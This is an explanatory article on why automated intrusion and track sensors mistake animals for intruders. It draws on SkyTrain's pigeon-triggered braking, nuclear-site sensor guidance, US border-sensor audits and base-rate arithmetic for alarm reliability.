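# When automated safety and security systems mistake animals for intruders

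## What does it mean for a system to mistake an animal for an intruder?

Pigeons on the tracks of SkyTrain, Vancouver's driverless urban railway, can set off alarms that make the trains brake automatically, according to *Pilot project introduces birth control for pigeons at SkyTrain’s VCC–Clark Station* (2019), a notice from the regional transit authority, TransLink. Burglar alarms, the fences around nuclear plants, rail tunnels and automated cars all rely on equipment with the same problem. It must react to something unexpected, often before any person has looked, and the cause may be a burglar, a child, a deer or a plastic bag. Equipment that mistakes a deer for a burglar sends a guard out for no reason, and the opposite mistake means that no guard comes when there is a burglar.

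### From sensor to action

The hardware varies widely, but each system goes through some or all of the same five steps: sensing, detection, classification, assessment and action.

A sensor responds to a physical change at the device. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes the common types in its 2021 handbook on protecting nuclear sites. In a pressure mat, weight pushes two metal strips together. An infrared beam runs from a transmitter to a receiver until an opaque object blocks it. A passive infrared sensor sends out nothing and responds to the change in heat when a warm body crosses its field of view. Like people, deer have weight, block light and give off heat.

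Detection happens when that change passes a threshold and becomes an alarm. It carries very little information. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also designs security systems, teaches trainees that a detection is only a switch closing in a circuit. SkyTrain's switches are meant to alert the train control system to people or large objects on the track at stations. According to McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014), which TransLink commissioned after two long breakdowns, one line uses pressure plates that trip at 10 pounds and another uses optical sensors. A soft-drink can is enough to trip a plate when a train passes over it.

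Classification means assigning a detected object to a category such as person, animal or vehicle, and a classifier is a program that does this. Many systems have only presence detectors, which are sensors that detect that something is there but not what it is. SkyTrain's trains stop when something is detected because, as Vivienne King told Global News when she was president of the company that runs SkyTrain, "we don't know if that's a bird, a piece of trash".

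Assessment is the step in which a person or a second system establishes the cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Roundtree and Chalk, 2017) gives this job to the alarm station operator, who also monitors the security systems and starts the response. The methods listed in the commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* include looking through a camera, asking an officer in a guard tower and sending someone to the spot. Action is whatever follows, whether guards set out, a train brakes or nothing happens.

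The harm a false alarm can do depends partly on whether assessment comes before response. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) describes a guarded site where the sensor trips, the console shows the alarm with video, and the operator assesses it before response forces move. On SkyTrain, the train brakes first and an attendant finds out why afterwards. A rabbit at a fence with good cameras may take up a few seconds of an operator's time, while a bird on the railway can cause passengers to fall before anyone has checked what triggered the alarm.

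Security engineers often use "detection" to cover assessment as well. The IAEA calls assessment the final step of detection, and Sandia's 2024 slides include the line "no assessment = no detection". Both count assessment as part of detection because an alarm that nobody investigates doesn't stop an intruder. The narrower sense, in which detection ends when the sensor's switch closes, is useful because it separates the sensor's errors from the operator's.

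### Where the error enters

A miss occurs when a real intruder or a person in danger raises no alarm, or raises one that the system filters out. The IAEA describes two ways a sensor can fail to detect a person. An infrared beam travels in a straight line, so a person can pass under it where the ground dips, and a passive infrared sensor is least sensitive to someone who walks directly towards it. Wear can also make detection less reliable. Metro Transit's *Detection system keeps trains moving safely through airport tunnel* (2022) reports that technicians periodically had to realign the old photocells in the light rail tunnel under the Minneapolis airport to keep the beam working.

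At the detection step, the difficulty is choosing a threshold. A plate that trips at 10 pounds should ignore a pigeon, but it will respond to both a small dog and a toddler. If the dog and the toddler weigh the same, no threshold can separate them, and raising it enough to ignore the dog means missing the toddler too. Electric field sensors detect bodies near a charged wire. The IAEA warns that high sensitivity in these sensors typically means more nuisance alarms, and it lists small animals among the things that disturb them.

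Classification needs much more information than detection does. For cameras, the IAEA suggests about 25 pixels per metre of the scene to sense that an object is present, about 125 to sort it into a class (its examples are animal, blowing debris and person), and about 250 to identify an individual. A person half a metre across the shoulders would span about 12 pixels at the lowest of these resolutions and about 62 at the middle one. A camera can therefore have enough resolution to raise an alarm but too little to show what caused it. Even with a sharp picture, a trained classifier can go wrong on an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the examples it learned from, such as a kangaroo for a program trained on deer and cattle.

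People make errors at the assessment step. The IAEA notes that the chance of a correct assessment falls as staff take longer to reach the place. An animal may have left before they arrive. People also tend to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms that have often proved harmless, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Bishop (2008) warns in *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, a set of Sandia training slides, that too many such alarms could make staff complacent in assessment. Finally, the action can be wrong for what is there, as when a train brakes hard for a pigeon on the rails as if it were a child.

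Whether a system has made a mistake depends on what it was designed to detect. A classifier that labels a deer as a person has made one, but an optical sensor that trips when a bird flies through it is working as designed, because it was built to respond to anything that crosses its path. Under an older NRC definition, this is a nuisance alarm, meaning that the system has picked up changes that "it was designed to detect" but that pose no security threat. The error comes later, when people or machinery downstream assume that whatever tripped the sensor is an intruder.

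The vocabulary makes it easier to confuse detecting something with detecting an intruder. A track intrusion alarm, which McNeil Management Services calls a guideway intrusion alarm, signals only that something has entered a railway's track area. But Roundtree and Chalk define an intrusion as one or more people being present in an area without authorization, which excludes animals.

### The four outcomes

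If the only question is whether an intruder is present, there are two possible facts and two possible responses, which gives four outcomes.

| What is there | Alarm | No alarm, or the system filters it out |
|---|---|---|
| A person who should not be there | Correct alarm: a man climbs the fence and the guard gets a signal | Miss: a man climbs the fence and the guard gets no signal |
| Only an animal | Nuisance alarm: a deer nudges the fence and the guard gets a signal | Correct silence: a deer nudges the fence and the guard gets no signal |

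The probability of detection is the share of real intrusions that raise an alarm, so it concerns only the top row. Manufacturers often quote it, but the figure means little on its own, as Sandia National Laboratories explains in its notes. If a sensor detects someone in all 30 test crossings, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability of detection is at least 0.9. A sensor with a true rate of 0.9 would still pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30 is roughly 0.04). The result also depends on how the testers move, so a figure from people who walk upright is a poor guide to how well the sensor detects people who crawl.

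Bishop uses the same term more broadly, for the probability that the sensor responds multiplied by the probability that the assessment is right. If a sensor responds to 95 of every 100 intruders and operators correctly judge 80% of those alarms, the sensor's own figure is 95%. Bishop's is 76%, because operators dismiss the alarms set off by 19 of the intruders. Anyone comparing two published figures needs to know which definition each one uses.

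The number of alarms that animals cause depends partly on the base rate, which is how often real intrusions occur relative to harmless events that can trigger the sensor. Where intruders are rare and deer are common, deer will cause most of the alarms, even if the sensor has a high probability of detection.

### Nuisance alarms and false alarms

The table does not cover alarms that occur without a stimulus, such as those from an electrical fault. These are false alarms in the strict sense, while a nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause. Roundtree and Chalk make this distinction and include animals among their examples of nuisance causes. The US Department of Energy's official definitions make it too. *Nuisance Alarm* requires a known stimulus unrelated to an intrusion attempt. Under *False Alarm*, the specific cause is unknown, and the alarm may indicate a failed component, a loose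 connection or a power fault.

The distinction between a faulty sensor and a working sensor that detects an animal matters because the remedies differ. An electrician can fix a loose connection, but replacing a working sensor will only provide another one that responds to rabbits. In an example from Sandia National Laboratories, an alarm is neither valid nor false when the camera shows a bird or a rabbit, because there was no intruder but the sensor responded correctly to an object.

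Official documents use "false alarm" and "nuisance alarm" much less consistently. McNeil Management Services describes alarms from birds and blowing newspaper as "false", in quotation marks. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US Defense Department design document, includes animals in its table of false alarm causes. The IAEA and Sandia's 2015 notes treat false alarms as one kind of nuisance alarm, so their nuisance alarm rate includes electrical faults. Even the NRC writes that detection systems can "incorrectly alarm" because of environmental factors, which fits poorly with its own older definition. A "false alarm rate" may therefore consist mostly of alarms caused by wildlife in one source and by wiring in another.

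Sorting alarms properly also takes evidence that may be gone by the time anyone looks. If a pigeon sets off an alarm and flies away before an attendant reaches the platform, the attendant finds an empty track and can only log the cause as unknown. Animals that left early probably caused some of the false alarms on record. Record-keeping is a weak point even at heavily guarded sites. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Maintenance and Testing of Intrusion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2017) found room for improvement in how Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, collected and analysed its false and nuisance alarm rates.

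### Two different questions

The table is based on the security question of whether someone is present who should not be. For railways and road vehicles, there is also the safety question of whether a train or vehicle is about to hit something, and the two questions can have different answers.

Both questions arise with a single alarm in the Minneapolis airport tunnel. A few people a year get into the tunnel, along with deer and the occasional raccoon, and sensors alert the control centre that "something, or someone" has entered, in Metro Transit's words. Trains stop for safety while transit police clear the tunnel. A deer isn't a trespasser, so the alarm is a nuisance for the police. For the driver of an approaching train, the same alarm is valid, because a collision would hurt the deer and could damage the train. A track worker with permission to be in the tunnel is a person but not an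 intruder, so the police would have no reason to remove them, but trains would still need to stop.

Which errors count therefore depends on the system's purpose. At the fence of a nuclear plant, a filter that discards every animal is an improvement as long as it never discards a person. On a railway, the same filter could discard a cow that endangers a train. SkyTrain's sensors exist to warn of people or large objects, so a pigeon is a nuisance there on either question, but a large dog might not be.

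### Fail-safe defaults and human overrides

Often the system cannot tell whether it has detected an animal or an intruder, so its designers must decide in advance how it will respond. A fail-safe default is the action a system takes when it is uncertain or broken, chosen to avoid the worst harm. Engineering definitions usually cover only the broken case. Los Alamos National Laboratory's engineering standards define a fail-safe system as one that reaches a safe state and stays there if a part loses the energy that activates it. The American rules for automatic train control, *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, describe a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. When SkyTrain's control computers lost power on 21 July 2014, the safeguards stopped every train where it was. Braking for an unidentified object applies the same idea to a system that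 is working but uncertain.

What counts as safe depends on the harm the designers fear most. Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* that when the power goes off, a fail-safe lock opens and a fail-secure lock stays shut from the outside. A fail-safe lock helps firefighters who need to get in, but the owner of a strongroom will want a fail-secure one. Stopping a train can also cause harm, even though it looks like the obvious choice. TransLink acknowledges that hard stops can make passengers fall.

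A human override is a person's power to cancel, confirm or replace an automated system's action. Its value depends on when the person can act. A SkyTrain attendant must verify that the track is safe before service can resume at the station, so a person decides when the stop ends but cannot undo the emergency braking. An operator at a monitored fence can dismiss an alarm before any guard leaves the building. This saves the guard an unnecessary trip if a deer set off the alarm, but if the operator mistakes a man for a deer, a correct alarm becomes a miss.

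## Why do animals set off so many alarms?

Most intrusion sensors measure something people and animals share, such as weight or body heat, so either can produce the same reading. Animals also pass most sites far more often than intruders do, and this causes more trouble than the similarity in readings. Even a sensor that ignores 98 of every 100 animals can produce hundreds of animal alarms for each intruder it detects.

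### What the sensors measure

A pressure plate measures only force, so SkyTrain's 10-pound plates cannot tell a small dog from a toddler. The reading also depends on how a body spreads its weight. A person walking puts all their weight on one foot at each step, while a deer spreads its weight over several feet, some of which may be off the plate. A 60-kilogram deer with only its front legs on the plate presses down with roughly 30 kilograms, about the weight of a nine-year-old. A person crawling also spreads their weight, so each plate in a row of narrow plates may carry only a little of it.

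A light-beam sensor measures how much light reaches the receiver, and it raises an alarm when something blocks the beam for longer than a set time. How long a body blocks the beam depends on its length and speed. A person who is 30 centimetres from chest to back and walks at 1.5 metres a second blocks it for a fifth of a second. A pigeon of the same length flying at 15 metres a second blocks it for a fiftieth. An installer can therefore filter out most flying pigeons by setting the sensor to ignore very short interruptions. But a person sprinting at 6 metres a second blocks the beam for only a twentieth of a second, so a filter much longer than that starts to miss runners. The filter also doesn't prevent alarms from a pigeon that lands in front of the beam or a dog that trots through it. Raising the beam above the dog's height leaves room for a person to crawl underneath.

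Fence-vibration sensors measure only the movement of the fence. Someone climbing a chain-link fence shakes it in a series of jolts, and a typical processor counts the jolts above a certain strength within a certain time. A deer rubbing against the mesh can produce a similar series, and so can a raccoon climbing over. An intruder who uses a ladder that doesn't touch the mesh may shake the fence less than the raccoon does.

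Buried seismic sensors detect vibrations in the ground, including footsteps. A person walking normally takes about two steps a second, and cattle and deer also walk in a steady rhythm. Four feet make a different pattern from two, but a sensor that only checks whether the vibration is stronger than a threshold doesn't use that difference. Strength doesn't reliably distinguish animals from people, because vibrations weaken with distance at a rate that depends on the soil. A cow 30 metres away can shake the sensor as hard as a person 10 metres away.

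Passive infrared sensors have the same trouble with distance. They measure the change in heat radiation as a warm body moves from one strip of the field of view into the next. The size of the change depends on how much warmer the body's surface is than the background and how much of the view the body fills. That share of the view shrinks with the square of the distance, so a cat with a side profile of 0.05 square metres at five metres fills as much of the view as a person with a profile of 0.6 square metres at about 17 metres. On a hot afternoon, the ground can be almost as warm as a person's skin and clothes, so the person may give a weaker signal than a fox does on a cold night.

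A microwave link has a transmitter at one end of a strip of ground and a receiver at the other. The receiver measures the strength of the signal, which changes when a body blocks some of the waves and reflects others. The flesh of any species is mostly water, which absorbs and reflects microwaves well, so the change in signal depends on the body's size and position. The beam is narrow near the antennas and wide in the middle. A rabbit close to one end may therefore block as large a share of the beam as a person crawling through the centre.

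Ground radar gives more information than any of these. It sends out radio waves and uses the echo's delay, strength and frequency shift to work out an object's distance, rough size and speed towards or away from the radar. Because the radar can correct for distance, a nearby rabbit doesn't look like a distant man. A deer and a man at the same distance are harder to tell apart, because they can return echoes of similar strength and both walk at a metre or two a second. Many radars also discard echoes with almost no movement, to avoid alarms from rocks and tree trunks. They can therefore miss a person who crawls very slowly, or who walks across the radar's line of sight so that the distance barely changes.

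### Where to set the threshold

Choosing an alarm threshold would be easy if every person gave a higher reading than every animal, but the two ranges usually overlap.

An invented example shows what the overlap does. Suppose a sensor gives readings on a scale from 0 to 100. Animals average 20 and people average 50, and each group's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which puts about two-thirds of them within 10 points of the average. These are the results at five different thresholds:

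| Threshold | People who raise an alarm | Animals that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 35 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 0.13% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 0.003% |

A graph of this has the share of animals that raise an alarm on the horizontal axis and the share of people who do on the vertical axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm. It climbs steeply, then flattens out towards the top right corner, where the threshold is so low that everything raises an alarm. Engineers call this a receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that comes from radar.

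Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve. Raising it from 35 to 40 removes about two-thirds of the animal alarms but misses 9 more people in every 100. Raising it from 50 to 60 removes nearly all of the few remaining animal alarms but misses 34 more people in every 100. Improving this trade-off requires a different measurement or a second sensor alongside the first.

The system stops detecting the people who produce the weakest readings: small children on a pressure plate, careful climbers on a fence, and people lying flat in a microwave beam. This is especially serious at a guarded site, because an intruder who has studied the sensors will climb carefully or stay flat.

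No threshold works for some animals. A 100-kilogram stag weighs more than most people, so a plate set high enough not to be triggered by it would miss nearly everyone. The bell curves in the example make the problem look easier than it is, because they assume that animals usually give weaker readings than people. That's plausible for rabbits and foxes but wrong for cattle.

Regulators have tried to limit both missed intruders and unnecessary alarms. *Nuclear-Power-Plant Perimeter-Intrusion Alarm Systems* (Halsey, 1982), a study for the American power companies' research institute, reports the goals that the NRC suggested in 1980. Sensors should have a probability of detection of 0.9, shown with 95% confidence. Each segment of the perimeter may have up to one false alarm and one nuisance alarm a day, provided that staff can look at the segment when the alarm sounds.

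One reason to keep both numbers under control is that guards have little time to respond to a real intruder. According to Halsey, a determined intruder who knows the site's defences can get over the barrier and reach a vital area in about four or five minutes, even with equipment on their back. Guards who are out checking an alarm set off by a rabbit may not get back in time.

### Why a good sensor can still be wrong most of the time

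One nuisance alarm a day sounds like a modest allowance. How much it matters depends on how often a real intruder comes.

In another invented example, a site has one intruder a year, and 50 animals pass its sensor every night. The sensor raises an alarm for 95% of intruders and 2% of animal passages. The 50 × 365 = 18,250 animal passages a year cause 365 alarms, and the one intruder adds 0.95 of an alarm on average. Intruders therefore cause 0.95 of every 365.95 alarms, or about 0.26%, so staff would check about 385 alarms for each one caused by a person.

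Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any site. Write P(I) for the chance that a given passage is an intruder, and P(A | I) for the chance of an alarm when it is one. The chance that a passage is an intruder and also raises an alarm is P(I) × P(A | I). Starting from the alarm instead, the same chance is P(A) × P(I | A), where P(I | A) is the chance that an alarm is an intruder. These two expressions must be equal, so dividing by P(A) gives:

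P(I | A) = P(A | I) × P(I) ÷ P(A)

In this example every alarm comes from either an intruder or an animal, so the overall chance of an alarm is:

P(A) = P(A | I) × P(I) + P(A | animal) × P(animal)

One passage in 18,251 is an intruder, so P(I) is about 0.000055. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives 0.000052 for the top of the fraction. The bottom is 0.000052 plus 0.02 × 0.999945, or about 0.02005. Dividing the top by the bottom gives 0.0026, the same 0.26%.

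The sensor's 95% is its probability of detection, but a guard deciding whether to run needs the 0.26%, the share of alarms caused by intruders. People who ignore the base rate tend to assume that the second figure must be close to the first, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson brought this argument into computer security, where "intrusion detection" means spotting attacks in a network's records. His example has a million log entries a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even a program that catches all 20 can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

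The same is true of the fence sensor in the example. If it caught every intruder instead of 95%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 0.26% to 0.27%. Halving the share of animal passages that trigger it, from 2% to 1%, would roughly double that chance, to 0.52%. An alarm would be as likely to come from an intruder as from an animal only if the sensor responded to about 0.005% of animal passages, or one in 19,000. That rate is nearly 400 times lower than the 2% in the example.

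Raising the threshold until an alarm is as likely to come from an intruder as from an animal would make the sensor miss most intruders. With the bell curves from the earlier table and the same traffic of one intruder and 18,250 animals a year, the odds become even at a threshold of about 65, where the sensor detects only about 7% of intruders. That figure is rough because it depends on the far tails of two made-up curves, and real readings may not follow them there. But whatever the exact curves, removing the last few animal alarms requires a threshold so high that most people fall below it too.

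Changing how many animals or intruders pass the sensor can do more. An outer fence that kept out nine animals in ten would raise the chance that an alarm was caused by an intruder to about 2.5%. Moving the unaltered sensor to a place with one intruder every night and the same 50 animals would raise it to 49%. A supplier's promise that most alarms will be genuine therefore depends on the customer's neighbourhood as well as the equipment.

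The example treats every passage as a separate event, but one deer grazing beside a sensor might set it off ten times in an hour. It also leaves out that an intruder may cross several sensors, which gives the staff more than one chance to notice.

An alarm can be useful even when it is probably an animal. Before the alarm sounds, the chance that a given passage is an intruder is one in 18,251. Afterwards it is about one in 385, which is 47 times higher. That is well worth a few seconds of an operator's time to check a camera, though it may not justify a long drive in the dark.

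This is why the NRC attached a condition to its allowance. The invented site, with 365 animal alarms a year, or one a day, would just meet the goal for a single segment. A plant with 20 such segments would have 20 a day. If it still had only one intruder a year, about one alarm in 7,700 would be real. An operator with a clear picture can deal with 20 alarms a day, but may pay little attention to the next one after months of alarms caused by deer.

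### The 2005 audit of American border sensors

Security sites rarely publish the figures needed to check this arithmetic, but some are available for the US land borders. By 2005 the Border Patrol had more than 11,000 sensors along the borders with Canada and Mexico, most of them buried seismic or magnetic sensors. Magnetic sensors respond to moving iron or steel, so a truck can set one off but a deer can't. Seismic sensors respond to anything with a heavy enough step.

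The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the Border Patrol, examined the sensors in 2005. Its report, *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), used every record that staff logged during five 24-hour periods that April and May in six of the Border Patrol's regional sectors, three on each border. The records included 31,787 sensor alerts.

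| | South-west border | Northern border |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alerts | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Alerts that led to an apprehension | 252 | 5 |
| Apprehensions as a share of all alerts | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Alerts whose cause staff never established | 62% | 7% |
| Apprehensions as a share of alerts with a known cause | 2% | under 1% |

The auditors concluded that more than 90% of the responses to sensor alerts were to "false alarms", but this percentage covers only alerts with a known cause. On the south-west border, those were 38% of all alerts, so confirmed false alarms made up about a third of the total there.

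The phrase also covers a lot more than animals. The auditors counted local traffic, people leaving the country and passing trains, along with a smaller number of alerts from bad weather, repair work and broken sensors. Most of these were nuisance alarms in the strict sense. The Border Patrol's logging system had a category for animals, but the audit gives no separate count for it, so we can't tell whether animals or vehicles caused more of the wasted journeys.

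The logs might not have settled the question either, because sectors evidently no longer distinguished between two labels with different official meanings. One south-western sector filed 10,252 alerts as "Unidentified" and only three as "Not Available", while another filed 7,503 as "Not Available" and none as "Unidentified".

The 2% counts only alerts that ended with someone in custody, so it understates the share of alarms that were right. Another 6% of the explained alerts in the south-west came from people who turned back, got away or were waiting near the line, and the sensor had worked in all of those cases too. Together, about 8% of explained alerts came from people crossing illegally, four times the figure for apprehensions.

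The auditors expected few border crossers among the unexplained 62% of alerts, because agents had found few among the alerts they could explain. This is reasonable if the two groups of alerts were alike. Many went unexplained because no agent was free or the dispatcher couldn't pass on the message in time, and neither has much to do with what tripped the sensor. In other cases, the agent took too long to get there. Cattle may still be nearby an hour later, but people trying to get away from the border probably won't be, so agents who arrived late could have missed more people than animals.

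The northern figures are easier to interpret because staff explained 93% of the alerts. The five apprehensions were 0.26% of those explained alerts, coincidentally the same share as at the invented site. Fewer people crossed there, and a lower base rate alone would reduce the share of genuine alarms from the same equipment. The number of agents available to catch people also differed between the borders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate.

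These alarms took up so much staff time because there was no quick way to check them. Cameras were supposed to turn automatically towards any sensor that went off, but in the field they never did. A communications assistant had to choose a camera and steer it by hand, if there was one nearby, and Border Patrol officials estimated that cameras covered about 5% of the border. At one centre the DHS Office of Inspector General found a single assistant handling the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras. The sector had three keyboards for steering them. Each south-western sector in the sample received an alert every 44 seconds on average.

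Camera sightings look far better than sensor alerts in the audit, with 57% of the 155 sightings in the south-west leading to apprehensions. But these cameras could not detect movement, so a sighting was recorded only if an operator noticed something suspicious on the screen, and anything that looked like a cow was not counted. The auditors warned that this made the comparison with sensors misleading. The sensor figures count alerts before anyone has assessed them.

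Staff could also adjust the sensitivity of each buried sensor to filter out unwanted alerts. This raises the same threshold problem, but for thousands of sensors in different soils. The audit does not report how many crossers a less sensitive setting would have missed. Finding out would have required counting the people who got through without setting off a sensor.

### What later audits found

The Border Patrol has since added cameras that detect movement and software that classifies what they detect, but false alarms were still a problem when auditors returned to the south-west in late 2019. *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) reports that agents at a California station routinely drove 45 minutes or more to check sensor alerts in places without video, and sometimes found that an animal or the wind had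 set off the sensor.

The same audit describes newer equipment, "innovative towers", which use artificial intelligence to tell people from other things and alert agents only to human activity. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that includes the Border Patrol, had put up 46 of them by February 2020. In terms of Bayes' rule, the towers are an attempt to reduce the share of animal passages that raise an alarm while still detecting people.

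It is unclear how well the towers do this. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that CBP had no formal process for judging whether its surveillance technology worked, and no reliable data for doing so. The description of the towers relied on information from CBP. CBP nevertheless expected to spend $28 million on 30 more towers in the 2021 budget year.

Poor records were an old problem here too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed how agents credited technology with helping to make an arrest or seizure. According to GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017), agents in the Rio Grande Valley recorded about 500 such "assists" in the second half of 2016 from a type of fixed tower that their sector didn't have. The Border Patrol responded with new training and a policy memo, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.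 Yet a few years later, supervisors told the DHS auditors that they still couldn't rely on the system's data.

Even accurate records of assists would not have shown how often animals caused alarms or how often the tower missed people, because an assist is a success. Judging how trustworthy an alert is also requires the number of alerts that led to nothing. The probability of detection is harder still to measure, because someone has to establish how many people crossed.

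The most recent audit, GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), counts 4,992 ground sensors along the Canadian border in September 2024, up from 3,542 five years earlier. About 60% of them can now send photographs or video, which addresses the worst weakness of the 2005 system because someone at a desk can see whether an animal set off the alarm. But seven of the eight northern sectors reported that poor mobile coverage had limited where they could use imaging sensors or how promptly the pictures arrived. The Border Patrol had also filled only 88 of the 115 posts for the specialists who monitor the feeds.

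The northern border had three autonomous towers in 2024. Border Patrol officials told GAO that the software can determine whether an image shows a person or a vehicle, and that nobody needs to watch the feed continuously because the tower sends alerts. Their description did not include an error rate. GAO also noted that the Border Patrol had not yet adopted measures of how effective its work on the northern border was, which GAO had recommended in 2019.

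The audit contains good evidence of how much base rates can vary. In the 2024 budget year, agents in the Havre sector, in Montana, apprehended 109 people, and the sector had 462 ground sensors, or about one apprehension for every four sensors. The Swanton sector, much further east, had 19,773 apprehensions and 1,393 sensors, or about 14 apprehensions per sensor. If animals were equally common in both places, and apprehensions were a fair guide to how many people crossed, the odds that a person caused an alert would be about 60 times as high in Swanton. Neither assumption is safe, and agents make many apprehensions without a sensor and never catch some of the people who cross, but the way crossings are measured probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

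The odds can also change over time. Swanton had only 1,563 apprehensions in 2019, or about two for each sensor, so its alerts probably became much more likely to be genuine over the following five years without any improvement in the equipment. Apprehensions across the northern border then dropped in the 2025 budget year and had stayed low as of April 2026, according to GAO. An operator who learned how seriously to take an alert in the busy summer of 2024 would have trusted alerts too much the following year.

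The government is now extending the automated approach. Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports plans to add artificial intelligence to 148 existing towers this year and install 50 of a newer type. According to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*, the head of CBP told a budget hearing that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test".

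What the test measured determines whether a pass means fewer animal alarms for agents. At the invented site, software that correctly rejects 99% of animals would still raise 182 animal alarms a year for one intruder. A useful result would give the share of people detected, including people crawling or partly hidden, and the share of animal passages that raised an alarm. The test would also need a lot of animals. If the target is one alarm in 19,000 passages, a trial with a few hundred deer would be far too small to show that the tower had met it, even if none of them raised an alarm.

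The software's opposite error, mistaking a person for an animal, is harder to count. If a tower that sends alerts only for people mistakes a crawling man for an animal, it sends no alert, so nobody has a reason to go and look. The old buried sensors at least left a record of an unexplained alert when they detected a person and no agent got there in time.

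## What happens when a driverless train stops for a bird?

Trains on Vancouver's SkyTrain brake before anyone checks what tripped the track sensors. In 2014, this happened about nine times a day. Birds caused some of these stops, but published figures differ on how many.

### From the beam to the queue of trains

If a pigeon flies through one of the light beams along the platform at a Millennium Line station, the broken beam sends an alarm to the train control system. If a train is approaching, it goes into emergency braking. Otherwise the system closes the section of track at the station, and the next train has to wait outside it. Trains further back then stop too. In 2014 a train ran every 108 seconds, according to McNeil Management Services, so a 15-minute stop could hold up about eight more trains.

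The pigeon has probably gone by then, but an attendant still has to check the track. McNeil Management Services found that this took from 3 to more than 15 minutes, depending on where the nearest free attendant was. During the two big breakdowns of July 2014, about 40 to 45 frontline staff were on duty for 33 stations and nearly 60 trains. Chris Bryan of TransLink later told Abbotsford News that a stop could last 10 or 20 minutes if someone had to come from the next station.

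It is less clear how a bird could stop a train on the Expo Line, which has pressure plates. A pigeon weighs about three-quarters of a pound, so about 14 would have to stand on the same plate to reach the 10-pound limit. Bryan also described lasers across the ends of the platforms that detect people walking onto the track, and said that a bird taking flight can interrupt a beam. If Expo Line stations also have these lasers, they are a more likely explanation than the plates.

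SkyTrain's third line, the Canada Line, can warn people before they reach the track. Daily Hive's *Are glass sliding platform edge doors feasible for SkyTrain stations?* reports that waving a hand or an umbrella past the yellow strip at the platform edge sets off a recorded announcement. The announcement may persuade passengers to step back, but pigeons won't understand it.

### How often the trains braked

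Until November 2013, SkyTrain had 275 to 300 track intrusion alarms and almost 125 emergency brakings a month. Staff then made the sensors more sensitive for safety reasons, and the monthly figures rose to about 450 alarms and almost 275 emergency brakings.

This is an example of the threshold trade-off on a real railway, but McNeil Management Services counted only the extra alarms, not the extra people, if any, that the more sensitive equipment detected. The new settings may not explain the whole rise in alarms, because the Expo Line's plates were old and sections of them were failing, which produces false alarms in the strict sense.

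Emergency brakings also rose more steeply than alarms. Before the change, fewer than half of alarms led to an emergency braking. Afterwards, there were roughly 160 more alarms and 150 more emergency brakings a month, as if nearly every additional alarm had stopped a train. The review doesn't explain this, but the more sensitive plates may have tripped mainly when a train was there to press litter down onto them.

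In the first eight months of 2014, track intrusions caused more than 4,500 delay events on SkyTrain. That is about 560 a month, more than the number of alarms, probably because one alarm can delay several trains. Intrusions accounted for about half of both the system's delay events and its delay time.

Even so, about 95% of the service ran within two minutes of schedule. If intrusion alarms accounted for half of the remaining 5%, eliminating them all would raise punctuality to about 97.5%. That figure understates the benefit, because it treats a 3-minute delay and a 15-minute delay alike and leaves out passengers who fall when the train brakes. McNeil Management Services also suspected that the constant alarms had led the staff who had to answer them to take them less seriously.

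### How many of the stops were for birds?

The 2014 review lists birds as one cause of the alarms, along with newspapers, other small objects and worn-out plates. It doesn't give the share caused by animals, but according to its summary, most of the alarms came from inanimate objects.

In early 2018, when TransLink was trying out falcons, Bryan told Abbotsford News that birds had caused about 20% of the delays from intrusion sensors in 2017, or 142 delayed train trips. At the worst stations, such as Renfrew on the Millennium Line, the share was 50%. Global News reported that Vivienne King, then president of the company that runs SkyTrain, gave 142 as the number of track intrusion alarms caused by pigeons. Both accounts could be true only if each alarm delayed exactly one train and all the birds were pigeons.

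Neither version fits the 2014 figures well. If 142 delayed trips were 20% of the total, there were about 710 in 2017, whereas delay events in 2014 were running at about 6,750 a year. SkyTrain would have had to cut its intrusion delays by nine-tenths in three years. TransLink was more likely counting something narrower in 2017, such as only the longer delays. On King's version, 142 alarms would be less than 3% of the total if alarms had stayed at 450 a month.

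Birds could therefore have caused between one in 40 and one in five alarms across the network, and a larger share at a few stations. Either figure probably leaves out birds that flew off before the attendant arrived.

### Falcons and birth control

TransLink had already put up netting and spikes and played recordings of birds of prey. Bryan said all of these worked to some extent, but none completely.

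For six weeks that winter, handlers walked a tethered peregrine falcon, saker falcon and Harris's hawk around six stations for eight hours a day, three days a week. The falconer, Kim Kamstra, told Abbotsford News that some stations had started with more than 100 pigeons and ended with six or eight. He told Global News that a flock of about 70 had disappeared from 22nd Street station. He expected the pigeons to drift back two to three weeks after the falcons left.

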